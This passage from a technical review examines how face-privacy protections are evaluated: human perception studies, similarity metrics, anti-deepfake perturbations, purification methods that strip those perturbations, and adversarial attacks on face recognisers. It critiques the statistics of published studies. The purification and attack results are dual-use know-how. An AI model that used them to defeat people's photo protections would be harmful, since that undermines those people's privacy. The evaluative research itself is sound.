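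With 100 faces per setting, each accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The fall from 71% to 60% as Square's budget grew could be chance, but the jump from 60% to 95% is too large for that. A majority vote can also be more accurate than the individual workers. If 11 workers each chose independently between two options and were right 60% of the time, their majority would be right 75% of the time. A majority that is right only 54% of the time therefore suggests that individual workers could hardly see the attack.

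The researchers conclude that no attack reached 100% success while escaping human notice. Their results support this only narrowly, because Bandits failed on just one pair out of 500 and people's 54% accuracy on its images is compatible with guessing. The chance level is uncertain, because "can't tell" always counts as wrong and the researchers don't report the mix of altered and untouched faces.

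### Filters that people might accept

A protective change may not need to be invisible if people already put filters on their photographs. *AuraMask* tests this with perturbations that imitate Instagram filters. The study recruited 630 people in two rounds of 315 and assigned each person to one of seven conditions, with 45 people per condition in each round. The conditions were no change, Fawkes, LowKey and four AuraMask filters: Moon (black and white), Nashville, Dogpatch and Sutro.

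Participants saw the original beside the filtered version, with a note that the filter was for privacy protection. They rated their agreement with eight complaints on a five-point scale called SAIA-8. The complaints include that the changes are immediately noticeable and that the filter makes "me" look less human.

Moon did best among the altered pictures in both rounds, although automatic scores rated it the least similar to the original. LowKey was the most similar and among the least accepted. Moon beat Fawkes by 5.7 points in the first round and 8.7 in the second, on a scale that spans 32 points if the score is the sum of the eight answers. It beat LowKey by 7.9 points and then by about 6.7. (The published table gives 3.36 for the last comparison, but the other differences imply that the figures are in the wrong rows.)

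The other three filters performed less consistently. In the first round, which used randomly chosen photographs, Nashville and Sutro beat both older tools, Fawkes and LowKey, but Dogpatch beat neither. In the second round, which used five clear portraits, all three beat Fawkes but none clearly beat LowKey.

In a second task, each person picked up to three versions that they would feel comfortable using on their own photographs from a grid of 14 protected versions. Moon, Amaro and Sutro were chosen most often. Two other AuraMask filters, 1977 and Sierra, were chosen less often than most of the others, so imitating a popular filter doesn't guarantee that people will like the result.

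The participants judged only the weaker version of each filter, which the researchers had trained against ArcFace alone. ArcFace matched 0.8% of pictures with the weaker Moon filter to the original photographs, but FaceNet matched 87.4% and a third recogniser, VGGFace, matched 99.6%. A stronger Moon, trained against two recognisers, cut all three rates to below 10%. The stronger filters could also alter the nose or leave ghostly shapes around the person, and participants didn't rate them. The study therefore doesn't establish that people would accept a filter that works against several recognisers. Participants also judged strangers' faces, although several complaints are about "my looks" or what "my family or friends" would ask. People may be much fussier about pictures of themselves.

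### Choosing the more similar face

People find it hard to give a number for how alike two faces are, so some researchers show them a reference face and ask which of two others looks more like it. In *AlignFace*, Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026) built 480 such triplets from photographs of 120 people in CelebA and a laboratory collection. The reference was an original photograph, and both alternatives were edited versions of it. Each edit changed 3 to 15 features, such as eye colour, jaw width or hair length, and the researchers hid the background.

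After passing a screening test, 78 raters, 35 of them White and 35 Asian, each judged overall similarity in 120 triplets. Each block of 30 trials included an attention check, and raters who failed it had the whole block removed.

Huang and colleagues report agreement between raters as Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed share of agreeing pairs of raters, *P<sub>o</sub>*, with the share expected by chance, *P<sub>e</sub>*:

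$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Their value for overall similarity was 0.604. If the two options are equally popular, *P<sub>e</sub>* is 0.5, so two raters would agree on about 80% of triplets.

The researchers then trained AlignFace, a similarity measure, on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. They counted how often each measure selected the same face as most raters.

| Measure | Agreement with raters | Points behind AlignFace |
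|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 68% | 18.5 |
| SSIM | 70% | 17.1 |
| LPIPS | 75% | 11.9 |
| ArcFace | 75% | 11.9 |
| CLIP | 79% | 7.9 |
| DreamSim | 80% | 6.6 |
| AlignFace | 87% | – |

PSNR's score was closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to AlignFace's score. ArcFace did no better than LPIPS, which is not specific to faces. AlignFace's lead over CLIP and DreamSim, a general measure trained on human similarity judgements, was not statistically significant.

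The test was probably small. The published differences, given to six decimal places, fit scores out of 76 triplets for the older measures and 61 for AlignFace, or multiples of those numbers, so the researchers may not have tested AlignFace on quite the same triplets as the others. If there were 76 triplets, ArcFace's 75% has a margin of error of about 10 points. When the researchers trained AlignFace on one photograph collection and tested it on the other, agreement was 81.3%.

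Huang and colleagues also removed triplets on which the raters split more evenly than 70 to 30. This raises every measure's apparent agreement with the raters. Suppose a measure agrees with raters on 75% of 80 clear triplets and on half of 20 ambiguous ones. Its agreement is 75% without the ambiguous triplets and 70% with them. Privacy tests often depend on subtle differences, and the triplets that show them are the most likely to have been removed.

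Raters seemed to rely on different features when judging faces from their own ethnic group than when judging other faces. In a statistical model of their choices, hair length accounted for 20% of the importance for own-group faces and 7% for other-group faces, while skin colour and texture together accounted for 3% and 15% respectively. However, the collection had 80 White people and 40 Asian people. If faces were assigned at random, White raters would have made about two thirds of the own-group judgements, and Asian raters about two thirds of the other-group judgements. Some of the difference may therefore come from how White and Asian raters judge faces in general, rather than from whether a face belonged to the rater's own group.

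PerFace used triplets too, but for anonymisation by face swapping. Kumagai and colleagues placed three different people's faces on the same CelebA photograph, so the hair and outline stayed the same and annotators had to compare the inner features. Each of the 6,400 triplets received three valid annotations from a pool of 18 people. ArcFace matched the annotators' choices on 70.1% of the test triplets, and a version retrained on human choices matched them on 91.7%. The retrained version averaged 86.2% in a further test on people absent from the retraining data.

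These tests used only triplets on which all three annotators agreed. This is a weak filter, because three people choosing at random between two options would agree a quarter of the time. Still, in two studies with quite different stimuli, ArcFace's agreement with people was between 70% and 75%. That is far below its accuracy at deciding whether two ordinary photographs show the same person, but its training does not reward ranking strangers by resemblance.

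### Scores that an attacker has optimised

Mecke and colleagues tested how well recognisers and people agree on images made to raise a recogniser's score. They generated 40 synthetic faces and 28 comparison images for each. The comparison images were small alterations of the face, blends with another face, or other faces that an optimiser had changed until the recogniser Dlib scored them as similar. A hundred participants gave 11,200 similarity ratings from 0 to 100 and, with each rating, said whether the two pictures showed the same person.

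| Comparison image | Dlib accepts | FaceNet accepts | People answer "same person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Small alterations | 86% | 65% | 57% |
| Different face | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Different face, optimised | 68% | 41% | 16% |
| Different face, optimised furthest | 99% | 70% | 31% |

Across all the images, the correlation between Dlib's distance score and the share of people who answered "same person" was −0.765, which is negative because a larger distance means less similar faces. On the optimised images, it weakened to −0.589. For FaceNet, which the optimiser had not used, it weakened from −0.712 to −0.38. FaceNet also accepted more than twice as many of the optimised faces as people did, so an independent recogniser is not a full substitute for people.

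The correlation may have weakened partly because people rejected most of the optimised faces, and a correlation tends to shrink when the answers vary less. The gap between 68% and 16% isn't subject to this effect. But the people in these pictures never existed, so neither answer can be correct in the way that a label on a real photograph can.

### What ten participants can support

Wang and colleagues also tested whether people would see a likeness in faces reconstructed by DiffMI, their template inversion attack. They asked ten participants about reconstructions from the templates of PartialFace, a recogniser designed to resist inversion.

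On LFW, participants judged the reconstruction and the target to be the same person 71.5% of the time. In another task, they saw two photographs of each of three people and chose which person matched the reconstruction. They were right 80.5% of the time on LFW and 81.0% on CelebA-HQ. The two wrong candidates were people whose similarity to the target was about 80% of the match threshold, which made the choice harder.

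The three-way choice is stronger evidence than the yes-or-no question. Guessing would score 33% on the three-way choice, and correcting the 80.5% result for guessing gives about 71%. On the yes-or-no question, a participant who always answered "yes" would score 100% even if they saw no likeness. That result can't be corrected in the same way, because the study doesn't report how often participants answered "yes" to a reconstruction of someone else.

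Each rate comes from 20 answers by each of ten people, or 200 answers. If those were independent, the margin around 80.5% would be 5.5 points. Answers from one person tend to resemble each other, however. With *m* answers per person and a correlation *ρ* between them, the effective number of answers is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With *ρ* = 0.1, the 200 answers give about as much information as 69 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about 9 points. It would be wider still if some faces were easy or hard for everyone. But 80.5% is still far above 33%, so the study supports the claim that the reconstructions show a visible likeness. The study is too small to show how the general public would do, whether some groups of viewers do better, or whether a rival attack with a rate of 75% is worse.

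### Strangers, friends and software

People who know a face have seen it from many angles, at different ages and in different light, while a stranger has only the photographs on the screen. In 2011, Rob Jenkins and colleagues gave British viewers 40 photographs of two Dutch celebrities and asked them to make one pile for each person. The British viewers typically made seven or eight piles, while Dutch viewers, who knew the celebrities, mostly made two.

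Nearly all the studies above used participants who didn't know the people pictured, which biases the results in different directions depending on the claim. Friends who see a filtered photograph will tolerate changes that make strangers doubt the match. Testing anonymisation on strangers can overstate how well it works, since a colleague may recognise someone from a haircut, a scar or a way of standing. A stranger may also accept a reconstructed face of the right age and general type that the person's sister would reject at once. Familiarity can affect a study unnoticed. The LFW faces in DiffMI belong to people who were often in the news, and some participants may have been familiar with them.

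Software uses different evidence again, because its front end removes most of the hair and all of the clothes. Mecke and colleagues' participants said they looked mainly at the eyes, hair, nose and mouth, and sometimes at details such as dimples. The pairs whose likeness Dlib most overrated were mainly of children, while changes of age, pose or accessories lowered its scores more than they lowered people's. Kumagai and colleagues warn that people may still see the same person in a swapped face after a recogniser assigns it a new identity. A low match rate is therefore weak evidence that a neighbour wouldn't recognise the person.

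### What a panel of pictures can show

Most papers print a panel of example images, which can reveal things that are not visible in a table of scores. In DiffMI's comparison on LFW, an older attack called DSCasConv matched other photographs of the target 94.96% of the time, against 94.72% for DiffMI. DSCasConv also had better LPIPS and SSIM scores. But in the printed images, its faces are small and blurred, while DiffMI's look like ordinary portraits. A panel can also show a face that passes the match threshold but is plainly someone else.

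A panel can't show how often any of this happens. Even if the authors choose eight images at random and all look fine, the true failure rate could be as high as about 31%, by the same calculation as for false accepts on LFW. If the authors picked the images by hand, the panel gives no information about the failure rate.

The caption should therefore state how the authors chose the images. They can choose at random or by a rule fixed before seeing the results, such as taking the first eight files in the test set. The figure should show every method on the same photographs, including those on which the authors' own method failed. Choosing extreme cases is also fair if the caption says so. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues print the faces that workers identified most and least often, and suggest from these that attacks are easier to see on brightly lit pictures with a lot of bare skin. Mecke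 and colleagues print the pairs on which people and Dlib disagreed most, and these pairs revealed the problem with children.

The display size of an example image also affects how visible an attack is. Shrinking a picture from 1,000 pixels wide to 200 averages each block of 25 pixels into one, which cuts independent pixel noise to a fifth of its strength. An attack that looks grainy on a phone can therefore look clean in a printed thumbnail. Authors should supply full-resolution files, or at least an unshrunk crop of the eyes and skin.

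Many panels include a difference map, which shows the amplified difference between the original and altered images. If the map adds five times the change to a mid-grey background, a pixel that changed by 16 out of 255 levels appears 80 levels lighter or darker than the background. Some software instead stretches each map to the full range from black to white, so a faint perturbation of 2 and a strong one of 32 can look identical. The caption needs to give the multiplier, and all the methods in a panel need to use the same one.

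## Testing protection against image generators and purification

People also use protective perturbations against software that edits or generates pictures of them. A face editor changes an existing photograph, for instance by adding a smile or sunglasses. A personalised generator learns what someone looks like from a few photographs and then produces pictures of that person in new scenes. The usual method, DreamBooth, fine-tunes a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion on those photographs, with a caption like "a photo of sks person". The model learns to associate the made-up word "sks" with that face, so the prompt "sks person in front of the Eiffel Tower" then produces a picture of that person there.

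To test protection against such software, the researcher first perturbs the photographs, then gives them to the generator and scores the pictures it produces. The protected photographs should still look good, because their owners want to post them, but the protection succeeds if it damages the generator's output. A high image-quality score is therefore a good result for the protected photographs and a bad one for the generated pictures.

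In *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation*, Li, Zong and colleagues (2025) used CLIP-IQAC, a quality score for pictures of people, to rate both protected photographs and the pictures generated from them. Lower scores on the generated pictures indicate stronger protection. On CelebA-HQ, photographs protected with the tool MetaCloak scored −0.01, and pictures generated from them scored −0.34. For three other tools, the protected photographs scored 0.39 to 0.51 and the generated pictures −0.29 to −0.34. Judged only by the generated pictures, MetaCloak would narrowly rank first, but it reduced the quality of the photographs people would post by far the most.

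### From pixel damage to identity

Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020), in *Disrupting Deepfakes*, ran an early test of this kind on face editors. They edited a clean and a perturbed copy of each photograph and compared the two results pixel by pixel. They counted the output as disrupted if the distance, which they call L2, was at least 0.05.

The researchers write L2 as a norm, but their published averages fit only a mean squared difference between pixel values that run from −1 to 1. If so, a distance of 0.05 is a typical change of about 28 levels out of 255, or a PSNR of 19 dB. They chose 0.05 as the threshold after looking at sample outputs from StarGAN, which edits features such as hair colour, and finding the distortion very noticeable above that value.

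Their strongest attack disrupted all 250 StarGAN outputs in the test. On GANimation, which edits expressions, it disrupted 34.9% of 4,000 outputs at the same perturbation budget and 93.9% at twice the budget. The average distance for GANimation at the smaller budget was 0.046, just below the threshold, so a slightly different threshold could have changed the 34.9% figure a lot.

Shim and Yoon (2023) argue in *LEAT* that a large pixel distance doesn't always mean a successful disruption. In one of their examples, an attack mostly changed the background and left the edited face intact. They therefore added two alternatives to the L2 test. A disruption counts as successful if L2 exceeds 0.05, identity loss (one minus the cosine similarity of the two outputs' embeddings) exceeds 0.6, or LPIPS exceeds 0.4.

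They tested this rule on 500 CelebA-HQ photographs and four editors. Their attack, LEAT, disrupts the editor's internal encoding of the face, while the older approach maximises damage to the final picture. The table shows some results for edits not used in preparing either attack.

| Editor and attack | L2 | Identity loss | LPIPS | Counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSwap, LEAT | 0.013 | 0.954 | 0.181 | 99.6% |
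| ICface, LEAT | 0.103 | 0.199 | 0.291 | 88.8% |
| Diffusion Autoencoders, LEAT | 0.030 | 0.419 | 0.443 | 63.2% |
| Diffusion Autoencoders, older attack | 0.050 | 0.172 | 0.451 | 88.6% |

The SimSwap result supports the objection to L2. SimSwap puts one person's face on another's picture, and after LEAT the swapped face had almost no similarity to the intended one. But the average L2 was 0.013, which means at most 27% of the outputs could have reached 0.05, so most of these disruptions would have counted as failures under the 2020 rule.

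The ICface result shows that the new rule still has the problem it was meant to solve. Identity loss can't be negative, so an average of 0.199 means that at most a third of the photographs exceeded 0.6. At least 55% must therefore have passed on L2 or LPIPS alone. On Diffusion Autoencoders, the rule ranks the older attack first, although LEAT changed identity more than twice as much.

The identity threshold is also lenient. A loss of 0.6 corresponds to a similarity of 0.4, well above the match thresholds that Kim and colleagues measured at an FAR of 1%. An output with a similarity of 0.3 would count as disrupted even though it would still match. A claim about identity needs a separate success rate that uses a calibrated threshold and does not count pixel damage as success.

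### Counting outputs with no face

Studies of personalised generators usually report two other measures. The face detection failure rate (FDFR) is the share of generated pictures in which a detector finds no face. Identity score matching (ISM) is the average cosine similarity between the generated faces and clean photographs of the person. If *D* of *N* outputs contain a detected face,

$$\mathrm{FDFR}=\frac{N-D}{N},\qquad \mathrm{ISM}=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\cos\left(f(y_i),r\right)$$

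where *f*(*y<sub>i</sub>*) is the embedding of a generated face and *r* that of the clean photographs. A protection tool should raise FDFR and lower ISM.

This version of ISM leaves out pictures with no detected face. If 60 of a generator's 100 pictures have no detected face and the other 40 have an average similarity of 0.5, the ISM is 0.5.

| Treatment of the 60 pictures | Calculation | Result |
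|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | (40 × 0.5) / 40 | 0.5 |
| Score each as 0 | (40 × 0.5 + 60 × 0) / 100 | 0.2 |
| Score each as −1 | (40 × 0.5 − 60 × 1) / 100 | −0.4 |

Two studies of purification, *Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), leave pictures with no detected face out of the ISM average and report FDFR separately. Li and colleagues must do so too, because one of their results combines an ISM of 0.255 with an FDFR of 82%. If the missing faces counted as 0, the detected ones would need an average similarity of 1.4, which is above the maximum of 1.

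Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, report ISM and FDFR but also combine them into one score:

$$\mathrm{FSS}=(1-\mathrm{FDFR})\times\mathrm{ISM}$$

FSS gives the same result as scoring missing faces as 0, which treats them the same as strangers' faces. None of these four studies scores missing faces as −1, which would rate a picture with no face as less like the person than a stranger's portrait.

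Scoring missing faces as 0, instead of leaving them out of the average, can change a ranking. When Li and colleagues added a tamper check to the protection tool Anti-DreamBooth, ISM on CelebA-HQ rose slightly, from 0.462 to 0.465, which suggests weaker protection. But FDFR also rose, from 46% to 52%. With missing faces scored as 0, average ISM falls from about 0.25 to 0.22, which suggests stronger protection.

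When nearly every output lacks a detectable face, ISM is calculated from very few pictures. SEAL, the sparse tool by Yang and colleagues, reached an FDFR of 93% with the prompt "a photo of sks person". If the study excluded pictures without a detected face from ISM, the low similarity under that prompt describes only about seven in every 100 pictures.

### Eight protections at four budgets

In *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*, Ye, Chen and Wang (2025) compared eight tools on 50 people from VGGFace2. They protected four photographs of each person at budgets of 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255, then trained a DreamBooth model on them. The table shows four of the tools. FSGM is a simpler version of Anti-DreamBooth.

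| Tool | Input PSNR, budget 4 | Input PSNR, budget 16 | Output FID, budget 4 | Output FID, budget 16 | Output BRISQUE, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSGM | 38.6 dB | 29.0 dB | 280 | 362 | −3.5 |
| MetaCloak | 41.5 dB | 27.5 dB | 275 | 449 | 10.2 |
| PhotoGuard | 40.1 dB | 27.2 dB | 266 | 422 | 23.4 |
| SimAC | 39.2 dB | 28.1 dB | 324 | 393 | 11.4 |
| No protection | – | – | 283 | 283 | 8.8 |

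SimAC damaged the outputs most at the smallest budget and MetaCloak at the largest, as measured by FID. At a budget of 4, five of the eight tools gave a lower FID than unprotected photographs did, so they had no effect by this measure. However, another table in the study lists the unprotected FID as 200 instead of 283, even though its figures for the protected photographs are averages of those in the first table. All eight tools would appear to work at a budget of 4 if the baseline were 200. The conclusion about weak perturbations therefore depends on which baseline is correct, and the study does not explain the difference.

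The quality scores also conflict for FSGM. At a budget of 16, its outputs score better than those from unprotected photographs on BRISQUE, but worse on LIQE, which is trained on human ratings (1.00 compared with 1.65).

Ye and colleagues report neither ISM nor FDFR, so their comparison doesn't measure whether the damaged pictures still looked like the person. Park and colleagues' results suggest this omission matters. In their test on 20 people from CelebA-HQ, the tool SDS(−) worsened the outputs' BRISQUE from 14.4 to 22.8, which would count as protection if judged by image quality alone. But FSS rose from 0.443 to 0.498, so the generator reproduced the people slightly better than it did without protection. Anti-DreamBooth improved BRISQUE to 10.0 but lowered FSS to 0.311.

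### Purifying the photographs first

Someone who collects protected photographs can process them before training a generator. Chen and colleagues tested four protection tools against three such methods. The simplest uses two standard filters, which smooth fine noise but keep edges. DiffPure adds random noise to the photograph, then uses a diffusion model to remove it, along with much of the perturbation. GrIDPure does the same in many small steps on overlapping tiles.

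Their main results are for one person in VGGFace2, with 30 pictures per prompt from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

| Training photographs | FDFR, "a photo of sks person" | ISM | FDFR, "a dslr portrait of sks person" | ISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 3% | 0.69 | 13% | 0.44 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 27% | 0.40 | 90% | 0.19 |
| Anti-DreamBooth, filters | 0% | 0.55 | 30% | 0.31 |
| Anti-DreamBooth, DiffPure | 0% | 0.61 | 30% | 0.50 |
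| SimAC | 3% | 0.50 | 100% | – |
| SimAC, filters | 0% | 0.71 | 13% | 0.45 |
| SimAC, DiffPure | 0% | 0.66 | 23% | 0.48 |

The two filters alone removed essentially all of SimAC's protection and about half or more of Anti-DreamBooth's. DisDiff also failed. Purification changed HF-ADB's results little, but HF-ADB had hardly protected the person even before it, with an ISM of 0.65 on the first prompt.

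Two months before *Fragile by Design* appeared, Yang, Cao and colleagues proposed a remedy called AntiPure. It targets the purifier, whereas most tools try to disrupt the generator's training. AntiPure strengthens fine patterns that a purifying diffusion model controls poorly and makes the model's predictions at different noise levels more alike, so the purified photograph contains artefacts.

Yang and colleagues tested AntiPure on 50 people from each of CelebA-HQ and VGGFace2, with four protected photographs and 30 generated pictures per person. The perturbation budget was 16/255 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 8 levels on the usual 0–255 pixel scale. After 40 steps of GrIDPure, AntiPure had the lowest ISM on both datasets, with 0.611 on CelebA-HQ and 0.548 on VGGFace2, compared with 0.642 and 0.585 for the best older tools.

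The ranking depended on how many purification steps the attacker ran. In a separate CelebA-HQ test, going from 10 to 40 steps raised Anti-DreamBooth's ISM from 0.602 to 0.639 and lowered AntiPure's from 0.636 to 0.599. Lower ISM means better protection, so Anti-DreamBooth ranked ahead of AntiPure at 10 steps but behind it at 40.

Even AntiPure's best results don't hide anyone's identity. An average similarity of 0.6 is far above the usual match thresholds, and the detector still found a face in at least 90% of the pictures. The researchers acknowledge that AntiPure may not distort identity and argue that its artefacts help people recognise the pictures as fake. Helping people spot fakes is a weaker claim than preventing imitation, and testing it would require human observers.

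Li and colleagues report 100% protection after purification, but they count a success whenever an online service refuses to generate a picture. Their method hides a message in the photograph. Purification corrupts the message, and the service then refuses to use the photograph. An attacker who runs a generator at home never faces this check, and the service could also refuse an honest customer whose messaging app had compressed the photograph.

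### Compression and resizing

Ordinary sharing can weaken a perturbation without anyone trying to remove it. Sun, Lan and colleagues tested this in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (November 2026). They protected 100 CelebA-HQ photographs, compressed them at JPEG quality 75 and halved their width and height. They then compared the edited pictures or talking-face videos made from these photographs with those made from clean ones. A higher SSIM or PSNR in this comparison means less protection remains.

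| Protection tool and task | SSIM before | SSIM after | PSNR before | PSNR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-RAP, editing | 0.513 | 0.881 | 12.9 dB | 27.4 dB |
| Anti-Forgery, editing | 0.842 | 0.892 | 23.9 dB | 28.3 dB |
| FaceShield, editing | 0.871 | 0.884 | 21.8 dB | 22.2 dB |
| FaceLock, editing | 0.520 | 0.602 | 16.6 dB | 17.3 dB |
| Silencer-I, talking face | 0.469 | 0.697 | 19.4 dB | 22.6 dB |

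DF-RAP was designed to withstand the compression that social networks apply, but adding the resizing step removed most of its effect. Sun and colleagues conclude that protective perturbations struggle with such sequences, although the results for FaceShield and FaceLock changed little in this test. The study compares everything with edits of untouched photographs, so it doesn't show how much compression and resizing alone would change an edit.

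The researchers also built a purifier, TIP-RSR, which compresses and shrinks the photograph and then restores the face with GFPGAN. It takes 1.3 seconds per photograph, compared with 17 for DiffPure and 408 for GrIDPure. Against FaceShield, edits after TIP-RSR had a higher SSIM than those after DiffPure (0.932 against 0.921) but a lower identity similarity (0.626 against 0.699), so the best purifier may depend on whether the test measures how well it restores the picture or the identity.

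### A purification test with a control

In November 2026, Park and colleagues purified unprotected photographs as well as protected ones. Their protective diffusion model (PDM) is a network that produces a perturbation for a new photograph in about one second. They trained it to produce perturbations that survive JPEG compression, resizing and added noise. The purification test used photographs of ten people from CelebA-HQ, a perturbation budget of 12 out of 255 and Stable Diffusion 1.5.

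The control makes it possible to calculate how much protection remains. For a purifier *P*, the share of the identity score that the perturbation still removes is

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{FSS}(P(\text{protected}))}{\mathrm{FSS}(P(\text{unprotected}))}$$

| Purification | FSS, unprotected | FSS, PhotoGuard | FSS, MetaCloak | FSS, PDM | Share PDM still removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.172 | 0.321 | 0.070 | 83% |
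| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.420 | 0.408 | 0.338 | 0.123 | 71% |
| Half size, bilinear | 0.415 | 0.404 | 0.339 | 0.176 | 58% |
| WebP, quality 75 | 0.437 | 0.453 | 0.404 | 0.221 | 49% |
| Noisy upscaling | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.411 | −1% |

JPEG compression removed nearly all of PhotoGuard's protection. PDM kept about half of its effect even under WebP compression, which its training had not included. Noisy upscaling, which adds noise and redraws the photograph with a large image model, removed every tool's protection. PDM is therefore useful against careless copying but not against someone willing to run noisy upscaling.

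### Transfer to other generators

A person posting a photograph can't know which generator someone will train on it. Park and colleagues prepared perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5, then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL on the same protected faces.

| Generator trained on the faces | FSS, PDM | FSS, PhotoGuard | FSS, Anti-DreamBooth | FSS, unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.070 | 0.172 | 0.308 | 0.406 |
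| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.076 | 0.191 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SDXL | 0.461 | 0.687 | 0.693 | 0.662 |

All three tools kept most of their effect on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but only PDM had any on SDXL, which replaces the image encoder, the text encoders and the main network. PDM cut the SDXL score by 30%, from an unprotected baseline of 0.662 to 0.461. Scores need to be compared with the same model's baseline, since the unprotected score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was only 0.406. The people probably remained recognisable, because the average similarity of the detected faces can't be much lower than the FSS. SDXL dates from 2023, so even success on it would be weak evidence of protection against the generators people use in late 2026.

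### Controls for a fair test

A purification test needs four sets of photographs: unprotected, protected, purified unprotected and purified protected. Without the purified unprotected set, damage from the purifier can be mistaken for surviving protection. In Chen and colleagues' test, GrIDPure raised the ISM of Anti-DreamBooth outputs from 0.40 to 0.66, close to the unprotected 0.69, but BRISQUE worsened from 36.9 to 46.2. Purification would seem to have strengthened the protection if judged by BRISQUE alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that GrIDPure over-processed the photographs, and they could have confirmed this by purifying unprotected photographs as well.

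Results also vary greatly between prompts and between people. SimAC's FDFR for the VGGFace2 subject was 3% with one prompt and 100% with another. The first prompt gave 97% for a second person. Without protection, ISM fell from 0.69 to 0.44 when the prompt changed, so an ISM of 0.44 could indicate strong protection or none. Each prompt needs its own unprotected baseline, and the test needs to include photographs of many people.

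Random seeds affect both the training of the personalised model and the pictures it generates. Thirty pictures from one trained model show only the variation in generation, so researchers should repeat the training too. In Park and colleagues' test, the unprotected FSS ranged from 0.389 to 0.437 across eight purification conditions. The purifiers may account for some of that spread, but with ten people, a gap of a few hundredths between two tools is weak evidence that one is better.

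Most of these studies measure identity with ArcFace alone. FaceLock uses a recogniser to prepare its perturbation, so testing it with a similar recogniser could overstate its success. Artefacts can also lower a recogniser's score while people can still recognise the person. Park and colleagues observe that subjects usually stayed recognisable behind the noise and texture that older tools produced, although PhotoGuard's average ISM in that comparison was only 0.175. A second recogniser with a different design and a small human study would test both possibilities.

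Averages can also hide the few successful fakes, which matter most because someone making a fake can discard the failures. If 5% of outputs are good likenesses and each output is independent, a person who generates 30 pictures has a 79% chance of getting at least one good likeness. Researchers should report the share of outputs above a calibrated match threshold and the best similarity among a stated number of attempts.

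## Testing defences against opponents who adapt

The purifiers that strip protection from people's photographs can also defend a recogniser against altered photographs. A fair test has to measure the defence's effect on both ordinary and attacked photographs, and use an attacker who knows the defence is there.

### How to count a defence's errors

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered photographs, or pairs of photographs, that the system gets right. Accuracy under attack, also called robust accuracy, is the share it gets right after an attacker has altered them. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, a recogniser that never declares a match would resist every impersonation but reject every honest user.

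A detector of attacked images can make two kinds of error:

$$\mathrm{APCER}=\frac{\text{attacked images passed as clean}}{\text{all attacked images}},\qquad \mathrm{BPCER}=\frac{\text{clean images flagged as attacked}}{\text{all clean images}}$$

APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) is the missed-attack rate, and BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) is the false-alarm rate. Both terms come from ISO/IEC 30107-3, a standard for detecting masks and printed photographs held up to a camera. The standard defines APCER separately for each kind of attack, so that good results on an easy kind do not hide bad results on a hard one.

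### Two early benchmarks

*RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared 15 ordinary recognisers, nine defended ones and two commercial services. It varied the attacker's goal, access to the recogniser and way of limiting the perturbation. It reported success rates at fixed budgets, and also searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled each recogniser on each LFW pair and reported the median. The table gives some of these medians for dodging, as a root-mean-square change in pixel values out of 255. FGSM takes one step, BIM takes many, and C&W (named after Carlini and Wagner) searches directly for the smallest change that works.

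| Recogniser | Clean accuracy | FGSM | BIM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 undefended models | 98.2–99.7% | 0.73–1.53 | 0.58–0.91 | 0.54–0.85 |
| JPEG compression first | 99.6% | 2.46 | 1.36 | 0.75 |
| Random resizing and padding first | 99.4% | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.86 |
| Adversarial training (PGD-AT) | 91.3% | 4.14 | 2.37 | 2.06 |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 91.0% | 4.37 | 2.70 | 2.38 |

JPEG compression is a strong defence against FGSM but no better than no defence against C&W. Adversarial training holds up against all three attacks but greatly lowers clean accuracy. On LFW's 6,000 pairs, 91.3% accuracy means 522 errors, compared with 24 at 99.6%. When the limit applies to the largest change in any pixel, the median dodging perturbation under BIM is 10.3 levels for PGD-AT, compared with 1.1 to 1.8 for undefended models. This is a big improvement, but 10.3 is still below the budget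 of 16 that many dodging papers allow.

*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) varied the attacker instead. It changed the type of perturbation (faint noise, printed spectacle frames, stickers or a coloured face mask), the attacker's goal, and whether the attacker knew the recogniser's training data, its architecture, both or neither. It also varied whether each photograph got its own perturbation or a batch shared one.

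Knowing the architecture usually helped attackers much more than knowing the training data. Against a version of FaceNet that recognised a fixed list of 100 people, stickers succeeded 1% of the time when the attacker knew only the training data and 92% when the attacker knew only the architecture. A single mask pattern shared by 20 people still fooled this version 91% of the time, compared with 21% for shared faint noise.

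Tong and colleagues also tested a published defence called DOA, which trains a recogniser on faces partly covered by adversarial rectangles. VGGFace retrained this way kept more than 70% accuracy against stickers and spectacle frames. Face masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time against four of the five retrained recognisers. On the fifth, FaceNet, DOA cut the masks' success rate from 100% to 24% but did much less against frames and stickers. A defence's result for one perturbation and recogniser may therefore not carry over to others.

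### Detecting attacks in the 2025 challenge

The most direct recent comparison of face defences is a competition at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB), which Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*. Teams had to detect attacked images in one track and recognise people despite the attacks in the other. Ten groups requested the data, and the organisers published results for the best five.

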